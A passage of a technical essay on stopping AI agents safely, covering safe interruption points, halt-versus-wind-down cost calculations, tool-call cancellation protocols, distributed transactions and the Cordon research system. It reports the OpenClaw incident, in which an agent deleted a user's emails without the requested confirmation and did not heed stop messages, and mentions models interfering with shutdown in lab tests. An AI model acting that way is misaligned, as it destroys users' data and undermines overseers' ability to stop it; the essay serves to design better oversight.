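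A programmer could in principle write code to repair objects damaged by Java's Thread.stop, but the stop could come at almost any instruction, and a second one could arrive during the repair. OpenJDK instead recommends a stop flag, a variable that the thread checks regularly so that it can finish in an orderly way. Java's developers first advised against Thread.stop in 1998 but, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, removed it only in version 26. An agent's half-finished work can do similar harm, for example when colleagues quote from a price list that it has only half updated.

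In the current version of POSIX, the standard interface for Unix-like operating systems, a new thread by default delays a cancellation request until it reaches a cancellation point (The Open Group, 2024). Some system functions are cancellation points, and a programmer can add others. A thread can also allow cancellation at any moment, but Linux man-pages' *pthread_setcancelstate(3)* describes this as rarely useful. If the thread was reserving memory or a lock, the program cannot determine whether the cancellation came before, during or after the reservation, much as the harness cannot determine whether an unanswered call booked a hotel room. Immediate cancellation is useful in only a few cases, such as a thread that only calculates.

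A thread can switch cancellation off during a critical action, but should do so only briefly because it does not respond to cancellation requests in the meantime. The Open Group adds that when components call one another, a component may switch cancellation off but never on, and must restore the earlier setting when it finishes. Otherwise the thread could be cancelled during an action that the component's caller wanted to protect. The rule also applies to agents that delegate work. A sub-agent that has just booked a flight has finished its own job, but this may be a bad moment to interrupt the larger task of arranging the trip.

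*The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) describes a way to replace one component of a distributed system while the rest keeps running. Kramer and Magee call a component quiescent if it is not taking part in any transaction, will not start one, and no other component has started or will start one that needs it. To reach this state, the component and those that might call on it first become passive. A passive component finishes the transactions it started and still responds to other components, but starts no new transactions. A quiescent component's data are consistent and stay that way. The method assumes that every transaction ends within a bounded time.

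Quiescence comes closest to a safe interruption point because it includes a guarantee about what happens next. But it protects only the data. Once the insurers' computers have processed the cancellation, every component may be quiescent while the house is uninsured. These methods also require programmers to decide in advance where stopping is acceptable, which is often impossible with an agent. An agent's harness can check for a stop request between any two tool calls, but stopping there isn't necessarily safe.

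### A task with no safe point in the middle

Suppose a delivery robot crosses an eight-metre road at one metre per second. If stopping means cutting the motor, the robot can stop safely at either kerb but not in between. It should check for a stop request before leaving the first kerb and then ignore requests for eight seconds, like a thread in a critical section. This is tolerable for eight seconds, but the same approach to an hour-long task would leave the operator unable to stop the agent until it finished.

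Whether a state is safe to stop in depends on how the agent stops. If a robot crossing a road responds to a stop command by continuing to the nearer kerb, every point on the road may be safe. But this requires a working motor and software, and a power cut would disable both. A designer should therefore also judge each state by the least controlled stop that could plausibly happen there.

Reordering the steps can create a safe stopping point where there was none. If an agent switching home insurance buys the new policy before cancelling the old one, the house stays insured whenever the agent is stopped. If it is stopped between the two steps, the household may pay two premiums until someone notices, so that state is safe only until the second payment is due.

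### Safe for a minute but not overnight

Suppose an agent that runs a greenhouse switches off the heating for a minute in January to recalibrate a sensor, and stops before switching it back on. If the temperature is 14 degrees and falls by 2 degrees an hour, and the seedlings suffer below 4 degrees, this state is safe for five hours.

If the seedlings can survive five hours without heat, whether an agent can safely be stopped while the heating is off depends on when somebody will come. If the gardener arrives at seven in the morning, the seedlings will survive a stop at three, which leaves them unheated for four hours, but not a stop at eleven the evening before, which leaves them unheated for eight. The greenhouse is in the same state in both cases, so a list of safe interruption points should include how long each one stays safe. That estimate should be pessimistic, since a colder night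 would shorten the five hours. A better design is a heating controller that turns itself back on after ten minutes without a signal from the agent, so that the seedlings' survival no longer depends on when the gardener arrives.

### Two agents whose safe points do not coincide

A shop uses one agent for stock and another for payments. For each order, the stock agent reserves the item, the payment agent charges the card, the stock agent gives the parcel to a courier, and the payment agent records the sale. On its own, the stock agent is safe to stop when it has no item reserved, and the payment agent is safe to stop when it has recorded a sale for every charge. On a busy day, the stock agent has no item reserved only just after it sends off a parcel, when the payment agent has not yet recorded the sale. By the time the sale is recorded, the stock agent has reserved the next item. A power cut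 that stops both agents that day will therefore stop at least one of them at an unsafe point, whenever it happens.

The operator can still stop the stock agent and the payment agent one after the other, but it matters which stops first. If the stock agent stops first, while it is free, the payment agent can record the last sale and then stop too. If the payment agent stops first, the stock agent is left holding an item for a payment that will never come. With Kramer and Magee's passive state, the operator doesn't need to work out which agent to stop first, because both agents finish the current orders and accept no new ones. In either case, the agent that stops first must be in a state that remains safe until the other finishes.

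*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but describes practices around multi-agent systems as still a subject of research. The shop controls both of its own agents, but it cannot make the courier or the customer's bank passive. The courier and the bank will continue to act on the last instruction they received.

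## Stopping at once, at the next safe point, or after a wind-down

An operator can stop an agent in three ways. An immediate halt allows no further action, whatever the agent was doing. With a stop at the next safe point, the agent continues its task until it reaches a state where halting does no harm. In a wind-down, the agent abandons the task but can take a limited set of further actions to reach a safe state, such as cancelling the flight of a half-booked trip.

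A delivery robot is three metres into crossing an eight-metre road when it receives a stop command. If it halts immediately, it is left standing in traffic. If it stops at the next safe point, it first crosses the remaining five metres to the far kerb. If it winds down, it goes back three metres to the kerb it started from.

### When waiting is worth it

The choice depends only on harm that is still to come. Four quantities matter:

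- L is the expected harm of halting now, including the cost of repairing whatever the halt leaves behind.
- r is the harm the agent does per minute while it continues.
- t is the number of minutes to the next safe point.
- p is the probability that the agent fails on the way there, for example by crashing, and leaves the same mess anyway.

Waiting therefore costs r × t + p × L. The operator should wait if this is less than L, which is the same as

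t < (1 − p) × L / r

The right-hand side is the longest the operator should wait. If stopping at once leaves nothing to clean up, L is 0 and the operator should not wait at all. Almost any wait is acceptable if the agent does no harm while it continues.

A wind-down has its own values of r, t and p, and the operator should pick whichever of the three stops has the lowest expected harm. Many repairs would be just as easy an hour later, so it is better to halt first and do them afterwards, when there is time to think.

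### Deleting emails and moving records

Suppose an agent is deleting 120 emails a minute from an inbox, and the user wanted to keep a quarter of them. If each lost email causes 50 cents' worth of trouble, the agent does 15 euros of harm a minute. Halting it leaves a partly cleared inbox, which might take 1 euro's worth of the user's time to sort out. Waiting more than four seconds to avoid that cleanup would do more harm than it prevents. Letting the agent finish a batch that takes another five minutes would cost 75 euros, so the user should halt it at once.

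Mail services often keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a while, so restoring them can wait. There is no reason to let the agent do it during a wind-down, because it has just shown that it can't tell which emails the user wants.

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database in batches of 200. It copies each batch to a file, deletes it from the old database and then loads it into the new one. The operator presses stop just after a deletion. Halting immediately leaves 200 records in neither database, and restoring them by hand costs 2 euros each, or 400 euros in all. Loading the batch would take three more minutes. The agent garbles about one record a minute, which costs 5 euros to correct, and there is a 2% chance that the load fails. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 3 × 5 + 0.02 × 400 = 23 euros, and it would still cost less than halting immediately if the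 load took 78 minutes.

A wind-down would put the 200 records back into the old database. If that takes one minute at the same error rate and has a 5% chance of failure, it costs 25 euros. This is so close to 23 euros that the choice should depend on whether the operator still wants the records moved.

The reason for the stop can reverse which choice is better. If the agent is writing customers' bank details into other customers' accounts, the harm may be thousands of euros a minute. With three minutes to go, an immediate halt is better if the harm exceeds about 130 euros a minute.

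The person pressing the button usually knows why they want to stop, and so has some idea of r, while the harness can estimate L and t from its record of open calls. A good interface would therefore show what is unfinished ("200 records in neither database, about three minutes to go") and offer both "stop now" and "stop when safe". If nobody can estimate the numbers, a reasonable fallback is to keep the wait short and let a second press halt the agent immediately. Many command-line programs treat a second Ctrl-C this way.

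### A grace period with a hard end

Unix-like operating systems have long used a two-stage stop. A supervising program first sends the signal SIGTERM, which the running program can catch to run its own shutdown code. An agent's harness could use the grace period that follows to let a tool call finish, record what the agent has done and cancel a reservation. If the program is still running when the grace period ends, the supervisor sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch, and the operating system ends the program without running any more of its code. By default, Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, waits 10 seconds between the two signals, and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, waits 30.

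A thirty-second grace period gives an agent time for only four actions if each round trip takes seven seconds. That is enough to cancel a flight and a hotel room and check both, but not to finish the three-minute database load. A developer can set a longer grace period, but then a harness that hangs also keeps running for longer. The period should be at least as long as the longest step that must not be interrupted. The clean-up steps need to be safe to interrupt, because SIGKILL may arrive during any of them.

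### Cancelling a tool call

Stopping the harness does not stop a request it has already sent to someone else's server. Many harnesses reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which the harness is the client and the tool's provider runs the server. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, sets out how a client cancels a request. If the server runs as a local program that exchanges text with the client directly, the client sends a notification with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. Over the web, the client closes the connection on which it was waiting for the response, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A dropped Wi-Fi connection therefore cancels the request, even if the user still wants it completed.

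A server that receives a cancel message should stop processing the request and send no response. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel that kind of request. The client should ignore any response that arrives later.

These rules work badly when a cancel arrives after the call has taken effect. Suppose the hotel books the room one second before the user's cancel reaches the server. The server may ignore the cancel because it has finished. Its confirmation may already be on the way, but under the protocol the client should ignore it, and over the web the client has closed the connection and can't receive it. Both sides have followed the protocol, yet the harness has lost the confirmation. Ignoring late responses makes sense for a search, because nobody needs the results any more. For a booking, the harness should record a late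 reply even if it never shows it to the model. If it has no reply, it should make a new call to check whether the reservation exists.

The Model Context Protocol has a separate mechanism for longer jobs, an extension called *Tasks*. The server can answer a tool call with a task ID, and the client then checks the task's progress at intervals. If the client asks to cancel, the server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes first.

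This is an improvement for interrupted agents, because the client can keep asking until it learns how the task ended. Clients are also advised to save task IDs so that they can do this after a crash. But the extension allows a client to delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it has sent the cancel. That is fine for a video conversion, but a harness that does this with a payment has no easy way to find out whether the money was sent. Even a final status of "cancelled" means only that the request ended before completion. The server may or may not have reversed the work it had already done.

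### Cancelling another agent's work

An agent that cancels a task it delegated to another agent may have even less information about what it is interrupting. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a standard for passing tasks between agents from different makers without access to each other's internals. An agent that cancels a delegated trip booking may therefore be unable to see whether the other agent is searching for flights or paying for one.

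Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the A2A protocol, states that the caller should expect no more updates on a task after cancelling it, if the other agent supports cancelling. The protocol also defines an error for tasks that are not in a cancelable state. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for a command that sends these cancels, describes cancellation as "cooperative". With this command, if the agent has already finished, the caller receives the final state unchanged and can tell that the cancel came too late.

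The most useful reply to a cancel would list what the agent had done so far. Agent Client Protocol (2026), which covers a different standard, allows something similar. The receiver of a cancel can return a valid partial result instead of an error, but it doesn't have to, so a caller can't rely on getting one.

### Where frameworks let a stop take effect

Developers often build harnesses from ready-made frameworks, which differ in where an interruption can take effect. Strands Agents' *Interrupts* describes pauses in which a person can approve or refuse an action. A developer's checking code can interrupt the agent only immediately before a tool call, although a tool's own code can also raise an interrupt while it runs. Interrupting before a call is convenient because the next side effect has not happened yet, but it is not necessarily safe. If the model requests several tools at once and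 the checking code interrupts one, the others still run. For example, an approval check on deleting old bookings does not hold back an email to the guests that the model requested at the same time.

Restate, a platform for long-running programs, comes closer to a wind-down. It delivers a cancellation as an error at the next durable step, a step whose result it stores so that the program can continue after a crash. The developer's code can catch the error and run durable clean-up steps before the work ends. Restate also automatically cancels any work the program has delegated. In Restate's example, a user sends a coding agent a new message in the middle of a task. The coordinating program cancels the running task and waits for its clean-up to finish before starting the new one. A clean-up that hangs would hold up the new task, so a developer would want to put a time limit on it.

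In AgentScope, a stop can take effect at any point during the model's reasoning or a tool's execution. The framework leaves the agent's working history in a consistent state, so the conversation can resume immediately. If the agent was paused while an external tool ran, the framework discards the pending call and records its result as interrupted by the user. The history is then complete but may be misleading, because the tool may have carried out the action anyway, such as booking a room.

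### How people interrupt agents

Most interruptions of coding agents do not seem to be emergencies. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users most often interrupted to correct the agent or because it was slow. The next most common reasons were that they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). The published list is incomplete, and some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but stopping at the next safe point would probably have been enough for most of these users.

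The wait for a turn to end would usually be short, since a typical turn lasts under a minute. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A harness that could stop only at the end of a turn would be of little use during turns that long.

People also seem to be less involved in the tasks where an interruption could leave the most work unfinished. Anthropic estimated that people had some involvement in 87% of the tool calls its customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude made these estimates and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

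An agent that carries out its own wind-down has to take in a new instruction mid-task. The web-task benchmark by Zou and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how well agents can do this. To interrupt every task at a comparable moment, they ran the agent to the end on the original request, then replayed the run and inserted the user's message partway through. When the message corrected a mistake in the request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 of the 165 tasks, compared with 4 when it received no message.

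Agents did most of their adapting within about ten actions of the message, and success rates then levelled off. If wind-downs follow the same pattern, limiting them to about ten actions would lose little. But these tests did not cover abandoning a task and cleaning up, which may be harder or easier than changing course.

Zou and colleagues describe a failure that would be serious in a wind-down. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. The agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the route form, and so report times for the wrong journey. An agent that acknowledged a stop and then cleaned up using an outdated list of bookings would make the same mistake.

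### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, could not use her phone to stop an agent that was deleting her emails, and had to run to the computer to stop it. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on a user's own computer and can take instructions through chat messages. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue had told it to confirm before acting. That instruction had worked on a small test mailbox, but on her full inbox the agent began deleting without asking.

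Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshot of the conversation, in which the agent issues a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, while Yue asks what it is doing. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails, but a conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

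Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The confirmation rule was only an instruction in the agent's history, and the full inbox was apparently too large to fit there. When a history grows too long, a harness may compact it by replacing older parts with a summary, which can leave out an instruction.

Her stop messages probably failed for a different reason. In release notes from the same week, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases that abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". This suggests that the harness had previously passed such messages to the model as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, an ordinary message sent during a run by default reaches the model only after the current tool calls have finished, and the model then chooses how to respond. The February version may have worked differently.

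The fix moves part of the decision from the model to the harness, where a stop command belongs, but it still depends on wording. OpenClaw requires the phrase to be its own message, so a user who types "stop deleting my emails" is presumably still relying on the model to comply. A stop button would be more reliable, since someone whose emails are being deleted is unlikely to remember a list of approved phrases.

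### The EU requirement for a safe halt

The EU's AI Act addresses the state in which a system stops. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Paragraph 4(e) requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate", intervene in their operation or interrupt them through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the system to "come to a halt in a safe state".

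This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. An assistant that tidies a private inbox would not normally count as high-risk.

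On a plain reading, a button that cuts the power satisfies paragraph 4(e) only if the system is safe wherever it stops. Otherwise the provider has to design the system to reach a safe point or wind down before it stops. The Act does not define "safe state", set a time limit for reaching one or specify who should carry out the wind-down.

### Who should clean up

The argument for letting the agent clean up is that it knows the most about the task. It can see the task's history, including the user's remark that the hotel matters more than the car, and it can handle problems that no developer foresaw. But the operator may have pressed stop because the agent was making mistakes, and a wind-down gives it time to make more. In some laboratory tests, language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

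*CancelTask*, part of the defence company Anduril's software for assigning tasks, gives the agent unusually wide discretion. If the software has not yet sent the task to an agent, it cancels the task immediately. Otherwise the agent decides whether cancellation is possible and must explain any refusal. Refusing may be right for a machine in the middle of a dangerous manoeuvre. But a faulty agent could refuse every time and give a plausible reason, so the operator needs another way to stop it.

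The harness can also do the clean-up without consulting the model. Each time a tool call succeeds, the harness lists a compensating action that would repair its effects, such as "cancel reservation 4417". After a stop, it works through the list. This is fast and predictable, but the list covers only what the developer anticipated. It has no good entry for a call whose outcome is unknown, and the harness can't run the list if it has crashed.

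A separate recovery process avoids that last problem. This program, which may run on a different computer, has its own access to the booking services, so it can work even after an administrator has revoked the agent's credentials. It reads the harness's log, checks which bookings exist and repairs what it can. However, it is slower and may lack information about whether the user still wants to travel. If it uses a language model to infer this, that model can make mistakes too.

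| Who cleans up | Main advantage | Main weakness | When the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Knows the task and can improvise | May be the reason for the stop | The harness removes its tools and uses the prepared list |
| The harness, from a prepared list | Fast and independent of the model | Covers only foreseen cases, and fails if the harness crashes | The operating system kills the harness, and the recovery process takes over |
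| A separate recovery process | Survives a crash and can check what exists | Slow, with little knowledge of the user's wishes | A person receives a list of what is still open |

An operator can calculate how far to trust the agent. Suppose its clean-up would save 60 euros more than the prepared list, but a faulty agent could do 6,000 euros of damage before the deadline. Letting the agent clean up is then worthwhile only if its chance of being faulty is below 60/6,060, or about 1%. If the harness first removes every tool except the one that cancels this task's own bookings, the possible damage might fall to 600 euros, which would raise the threshold to about 9%.

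The relevant failure rate is the agent's rate after somebody has pressed stop, which is higher than its everyday rate because seeing an agent go wrong is one reason people stop it. A user who is only changing the dates of a trip has little reason to distrust the agent and can reasonably let it cancel the old booking. Someone who has just watched it delete the wrong emails should halt it and leave the repair to something else.

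The deadline should limit the number of actions as well as the time. An agent as fast as the email agent above could make another 60 deletions in a 30-second grace period.

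## Atomic transactions and why they fail across independent services

Database designers solved one version of the clean-up problem decades ago with atomic transactions, which make a group of changes take effect completely or not at all. If an agent could book a trip this way, interrupting it could never leave the trip half booked. Developers can get this guarantee within a single database, but not across the separate systems of an airline, a hotel and a car rental company.

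### How one database makes a group of changes atomic

A transaction is a group of changes that a program asks a database to treat as one. *Aries*, a set of lecture notes by Ghodsi and Stoica (2018), defines atomicity as the property that all of a transaction's actions happen or none do. Once the transaction commits, its effects are permanent.

A database changes rows one at a time, so the power can fail between two changes. Databases guard against this with a write-ahead log, a file that records each change before the changed row reaches the disk. To commit, the database adds a commit record to the log and forces the log onto the disk. It reports success to the program only after this step, according to course slides from Georgia Tech. The whole group of changes therefore survives if and only if the commit record reached the disk.

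Suppose a program moves 100 euros from account A, which holds 500, to account B, which holds 200, and each log record goes straight to disk.

| Moment of the crash | What the log holds | A and B after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first change | Nothing | 500 and 200 |
| After the change to A | The change to A | 500 and 200 |
| After both changes, before the commit record | Both changes | 500 and 200 |
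| After the commit record, before the program hears of it | Both changes and the commit | 400 and 300 |
| After the program hears of it, before B's new row is on disk | Both changes and the commit | 400 and 300 |

The restart follows a method that Mohan, Haderle and colleagues described in *ARIES* (1992). The database reads the log to find which transactions never committed. It then repeats every logged change that is missing from the disk, including those of unfinished transactions, and finally undoes the unfinished transactions. Repeating all the missing changes first returns the data to their exact state at the crash, so the undo always starts from a known point. The database also logs the undo steps, so it can continue the repair if a second crash interrupts it.

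### What an interrupted agent gains, and what it costs others

If someone kills an agent during a transaction, the database detects the closed connection and undoes the changes, without any action from the model or the harness. The killed Java thread described earlier could leave the accounts 100 euros short, but a database would put the money back. Similarly, if one insurer kept both of a household's policies in the same database, an agent could cancel the old one and buy the new one in a single transaction, and stopping it at any point could not leave the house without cover.

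The fourth row of the table is still awkward, because the money has moved but the harness has not received confirmation. The harness can look up the balances afterwards, though, and will find either the whole transfer or none of it. Atomicity also does not protect against a wrong decision. If the agent moves 1,000 euros instead of 100, the database will commit the transfer just as reliably.

Atomic transactions make other users wait, because a database locks the rows a transaction changes until the transaction ends. Ordinary code may hold such a lock for a few milliseconds. An agent that needs 20 more round trips of seven seconds each after its first change holds it for 140 seconds. If the row is the stock count of an item that a shop sells every two seconds, 70 orders are waiting by then. If the agent stops to ask the user a question, the shop can't sell the item until the user answers,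 which might not be until the next morning.

Interrupting a long transaction also undoes more work. Killing an agent three hours into one rolls back three hours of good work along with the unfinished step.

A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the model's reasoning outside the transaction. The agent reads what it needs and draws up a list of changes. The harness then applies the list in one short transaction, after checking that the relevant rows haven't changed since the agent read them. If they have, the agent must revise its list. Stopping the agent before that transaction leaves the database unchanged, and the transaction itself takes milliseconds.

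### Two-phase commit

Three companies have three databases, each with its own log, so no single commit record can settle the whole trip. Two-phase commit deals with this by having a coordinator make one decision for everyone. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, give a precise account of it. Suppose that an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm all support the protocol, and that the agent's harness acts as coordinator:

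- Prepare: the airline saves the booking in a form that it can still either complete or drop, and tells the harness that it is prepared. The harness then asks the hotel and the car firm to prepare.
- Vote: each of them answers that it is prepared, or backs out. A company that has voted to go ahead can no longer back out on its own.
- Decide: if all three are prepared, the harness records "commit" on its own disk and tells them to complete the bookings. If one backs out or takes too long, it tells the others to abort.

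When nothing goes wrong, this takes eight messages.

Suppose someone kills the harness just after the last vote. The hotel has set a room aside and hears nothing more. If it releases the room and the harness had already told the airline to commit, the traveller has a flight but no room. If it completes the booking and the harness had decided to abort because the car firm's vote came too late, the traveller has a room but no flight. The hotel could ask the other two companies, which helps if one of them has heard the decision. But if both are also waiting, the decision may exist only on the harness's disk, and all three companies must keep the seat, the room and the car locked until the harness comes back. Engineers call participants in this state "blocked" and "in doubt".

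This is a problem for an agent that people may stop at any time. Killing the agent during a transaction in a single database releases its locks, but killing it after the votes in two-phase commit leaves them in place. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, performs the prepare step with a command called *PREPARE TRANSACTION*. According to its manual page, the database stores a prepared transaction on disk and detaches it from the program's connection, so the transaction and its locks survive even if the program ends or the database crashes. In extreme cases, a forgotten prepared transaction can force the whole database to shut down. An administrator can end the transaction with one command, but has to know or guess what the other participants did.

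According to PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* documentation, transactions should stay in the prepared state only very briefly, though outages elsewhere can prolong it. The feature is intended for external transaction managers, which are programs that track whether each transaction should be committed or rolled back.

Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit reduces the risk by replacing the single coordinator with several that decide by majority. Three coordinators can still reach a decision if one fails, and five can if two fail. Ordinary two-phase commit is the special case with one coordinator, so it can't tolerate a coordinator failure. *Consus* (2016) explains that Google's Spanner database instead makes each participant fault-tolerant by running it as a group of machines. Three-phase commit adds a round of messages before the decision, but *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes ordinary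 two-phase commit with highly resilient participants as often preferable.

The harness is about the worst place to run the coordinator, because a stop command kills the harness. If a separate service coordinates instead, an operator can safely kill the agent at any moment. If the agent hasn't yet requested a commit, the coordinator times out and aborts the transaction; otherwise, it finishes the transaction. A company can set this up for its own databases, but it can't require an airline to take part.

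### Why independent companies don't take part

Ordinary web services usually give an agent one call to make a booking and perhaps another to cancel it, but none to prepare a booking and then complete or abandon it as the agent decides. Email has no prepared state either, since a message is either still with the sender or on its way.

A hotel could add a prepare step, but once it voted to go ahead, a stranger's program would control one of its rooms until that program committed or aborted the transaction. If the program crashed before a holiday weekend, the hotel could neither sell the room nor cancel the booking. A malicious customer could prepare bookings for every room and then disappear. Inside one company, an administrator can call the team that runs the coordinator, but a hotel has nobody to call if the coordinator was running on a traveller's laptop that has shut down.

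The companies would also depend on one another's reliability. If each service is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all three are available together 99.7% of the time, and a task with ten services would have all of them available 99.0% of the time.

In *Life beyond Distributed Transactions*, a 2007 position paper written while he worked at Amazon, Helland concluded that most applications should stop relying on atomic changes across machines. He had spent much of his career building such transactions. In the paper's updated version, he compares them to an aeroplane that needs all its engines to fly, so each added engine makes it less dependable. He accepts that systems like Spanner work, but says that most developers don't have access to them.

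His alternative divides an application's data into entities, each of which fits on one machine. An order might be one entity and the warehouse's stock of an item another. A change can be atomic only within a single entity. Entities communicate by messages, which may arrive twice or out of order, and each entity keeps a record of its dealings with each partner. Helland calls this record an activity.

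Without a distributed transaction, an application can't be sure what its partners will do. A distributed transaction handles this uncertainty by locking data until the outcome is known. Helland instead handles it through existing business practices, such as reserved stock, time limits and cancellation clauses. For example, a warehouse sets an item aside for an order and later learns whether the customer wants it. In his example of a house purchase, the buyer, the seller and the mortgage company each sign an agreement with an escrow company without knowing the outcome, and only the escrow company can complete the deal.

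Much of the argument concerns applications spread over thousands of machines, which is not the usual problem for an agent arranging a trip. Helland mentions only briefly that an application may have to cross trust boundaries, but for agents this is the stronger reason atomic transactions fail, because the hotel would have no reason to let a stranger lock its rooms even if every machine were perfectly reliable.

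But his record of each partner is directly useful. A harness could store, for every service, what the agent requested, what the service returned and when any reservation expires. It should also keep this record outside the conversation history, where a summary could drop it, as apparently happened to the confirmation rule in the OpenClaw case.

### Try, confirm or cancel

The nearest substitute for two-phase commit between companies is try-confirm-cancel. The agent first makes a temporary reservation with each service. If all the reservations succeed, it confirms them, and otherwise it cancels them. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, worked out how to do this with ordinary web requests, using a journey with two airlines as their example. Each airline sees only a reservation and doesn't need to know that it belongs to a larger transaction. But it has to meet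 several demands:

- It must offer a reservation separate from the purchase, and return a web address for it together with the time at which it expires.
- It must hold the seat until that time.
- It must accept a confirmation at that address and treat a repeated confirmation as the same one, so that a coordinator can safely try again after a crash.
- It must release the seat by itself if no confirmation arrives in time.

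Cancelling a reservation early is optional, but it lets the airline resell the seat sooner. A service may ignore the cancellation because the reservation will expire anyway.

The expiry time makes this scheme much better for interrupted agents than two-phase commit. While the agent is only collecting reservations, anyone can kill it and the reservations will lapse without any cleanup. Every moment of this phase is therefore a safe interruption point, if the reservations are free and the user loses nothing when they lapse. The airline also accepts this scheme more readily because it decides how long it will wait.

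But the expiry time can also break atomicity. Suppose the airline holds a seat until 10:15 and the hotel holds a room until 10:30. The coordinator confirms the room at 10:06, crashes, and restarts at 10:20. By then the airline has released the seat, so the traveller has paid for a room but has no flight. Under Pardon and Pautasso's design, the coordinator reports a conflict and can list which reservations it confirmed, but a person has to resolve it. Two-phase commit would have kept the seat locked until the coordinator returned, whereas try-confirm-cancel lets the airline stop waiting but risks leaving the bookings inconsistent.

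Careful timing makes this rarer. Pardon and Pautasso allow a coordinator to give up before it confirms anything if a reservation is too close to expiry. Confirming reservations in order of expiry also helps. In the example, the coordinator would have confirmed the seat at 10:06 and, after restarting, still had ten minutes to confirm the room.

*Making Try-Confirm/Cancel Easy with MicroTx*, a blog post from Oracle, which sells software that supports the pattern, describes an expiry time as optional but strongly recommended. For agents, it should be compulsory. Without one, an agent that stops before confirming can leave a room reserved indefinitely, which is the same problem as a blocked participant.

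Other customers can see the effects of these reservations before they are confirmed or cancelled. Someone may find a flight full at 10:00 and buy a more expensive ticket elsewhere, although a seat becomes free at 10:15. Agents could make this common. If five travellers' agents each reserve one room at each of three hotels while comparing prices, they hold 15 rooms and buy only five. Hotels may then shorten the holds or charge for them. Pardon and Pautasso mention offering longer holds for a fee.

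Some steps can't be done tentatively. An agent can't provisionally email five guests, so it should email them only after it has confirmed the bookings. If a company sells only firm bookings, the agent must buy first and cancel later if the rest fails, as in a saga.

### Cordon

Two research systems from 2026 try to give agents something like a database transaction. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places a layer between the agent and its tools that treats a whole task as one transaction. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a private copy that only the agent can see, which the paper calls shadow state. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox. It also tracks which results the agent used to produce later ones.

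At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it, writes a note and drafts a message to co-workers. Each step looks harmless, and a check of the message alone could miss that it derives from a file containing a secret. If the task passes, Cordon copies the edited files into the real workspace and then releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

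Before it commits, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the staged changes. Like a database's log, the manifest lets the system work out what to do after a crash:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that any command ran | Aborts |
| Commands partly carried out | Asks for a manual review |
| Checking the task | Checks it again |
| Committing the files | Completes the commit if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
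| A message sent, its fate unclear | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

The second row matters most for interruptions because a person may well press stop while a command is running. Cordon can't prove how far the command got, so it leaves the decision to someone else.

Only the file changes are atomic, and only when they go through Cordon. The messages are staged. A crash before their release does no harm, but Cordon releases them one at a time, so a crash partway through can leave only two of the five guests informed. The commit also handles files and messages separately, so a crash between the two can leave a note in the workspace that colleagues know about the fault while the message to them is still in the outbox, where Cordon keeps it pending. Once a message has gone out, Cordon can only record it for an audit or a compensating action.

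Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as writing to a sensitive configuration file or deleting many files at once. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 of the actions beforehand, detected five afterwards and missed 26, whereas Cordon stopped all 45. But the same team built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. The test also measured only whether Cordon catches forbidden actions, so it doesn't show whether a stopped agent leaves partial changes behind.

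The rollback tests are closer to the problem of interruption. In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon undid the failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two standard commands of Git, the version-control system most programmers use, left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could never continue. Adding a command that deletes untracked files raised the successes to 12 of 15. The other three failed because Git did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon was more thorough but slower, taking 179 milliseconds to run the failed step, undo it and check the result, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. All these figures are for files on the agent's own machine, where atomicity is easiest to achieve.

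Cordon did not seem to make agents worse at ordinary work. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, agents scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, which Chen and colleagues treat as no real difference. On the risky tasks, waiting for approvals raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved everything.

### Agentic Transaction

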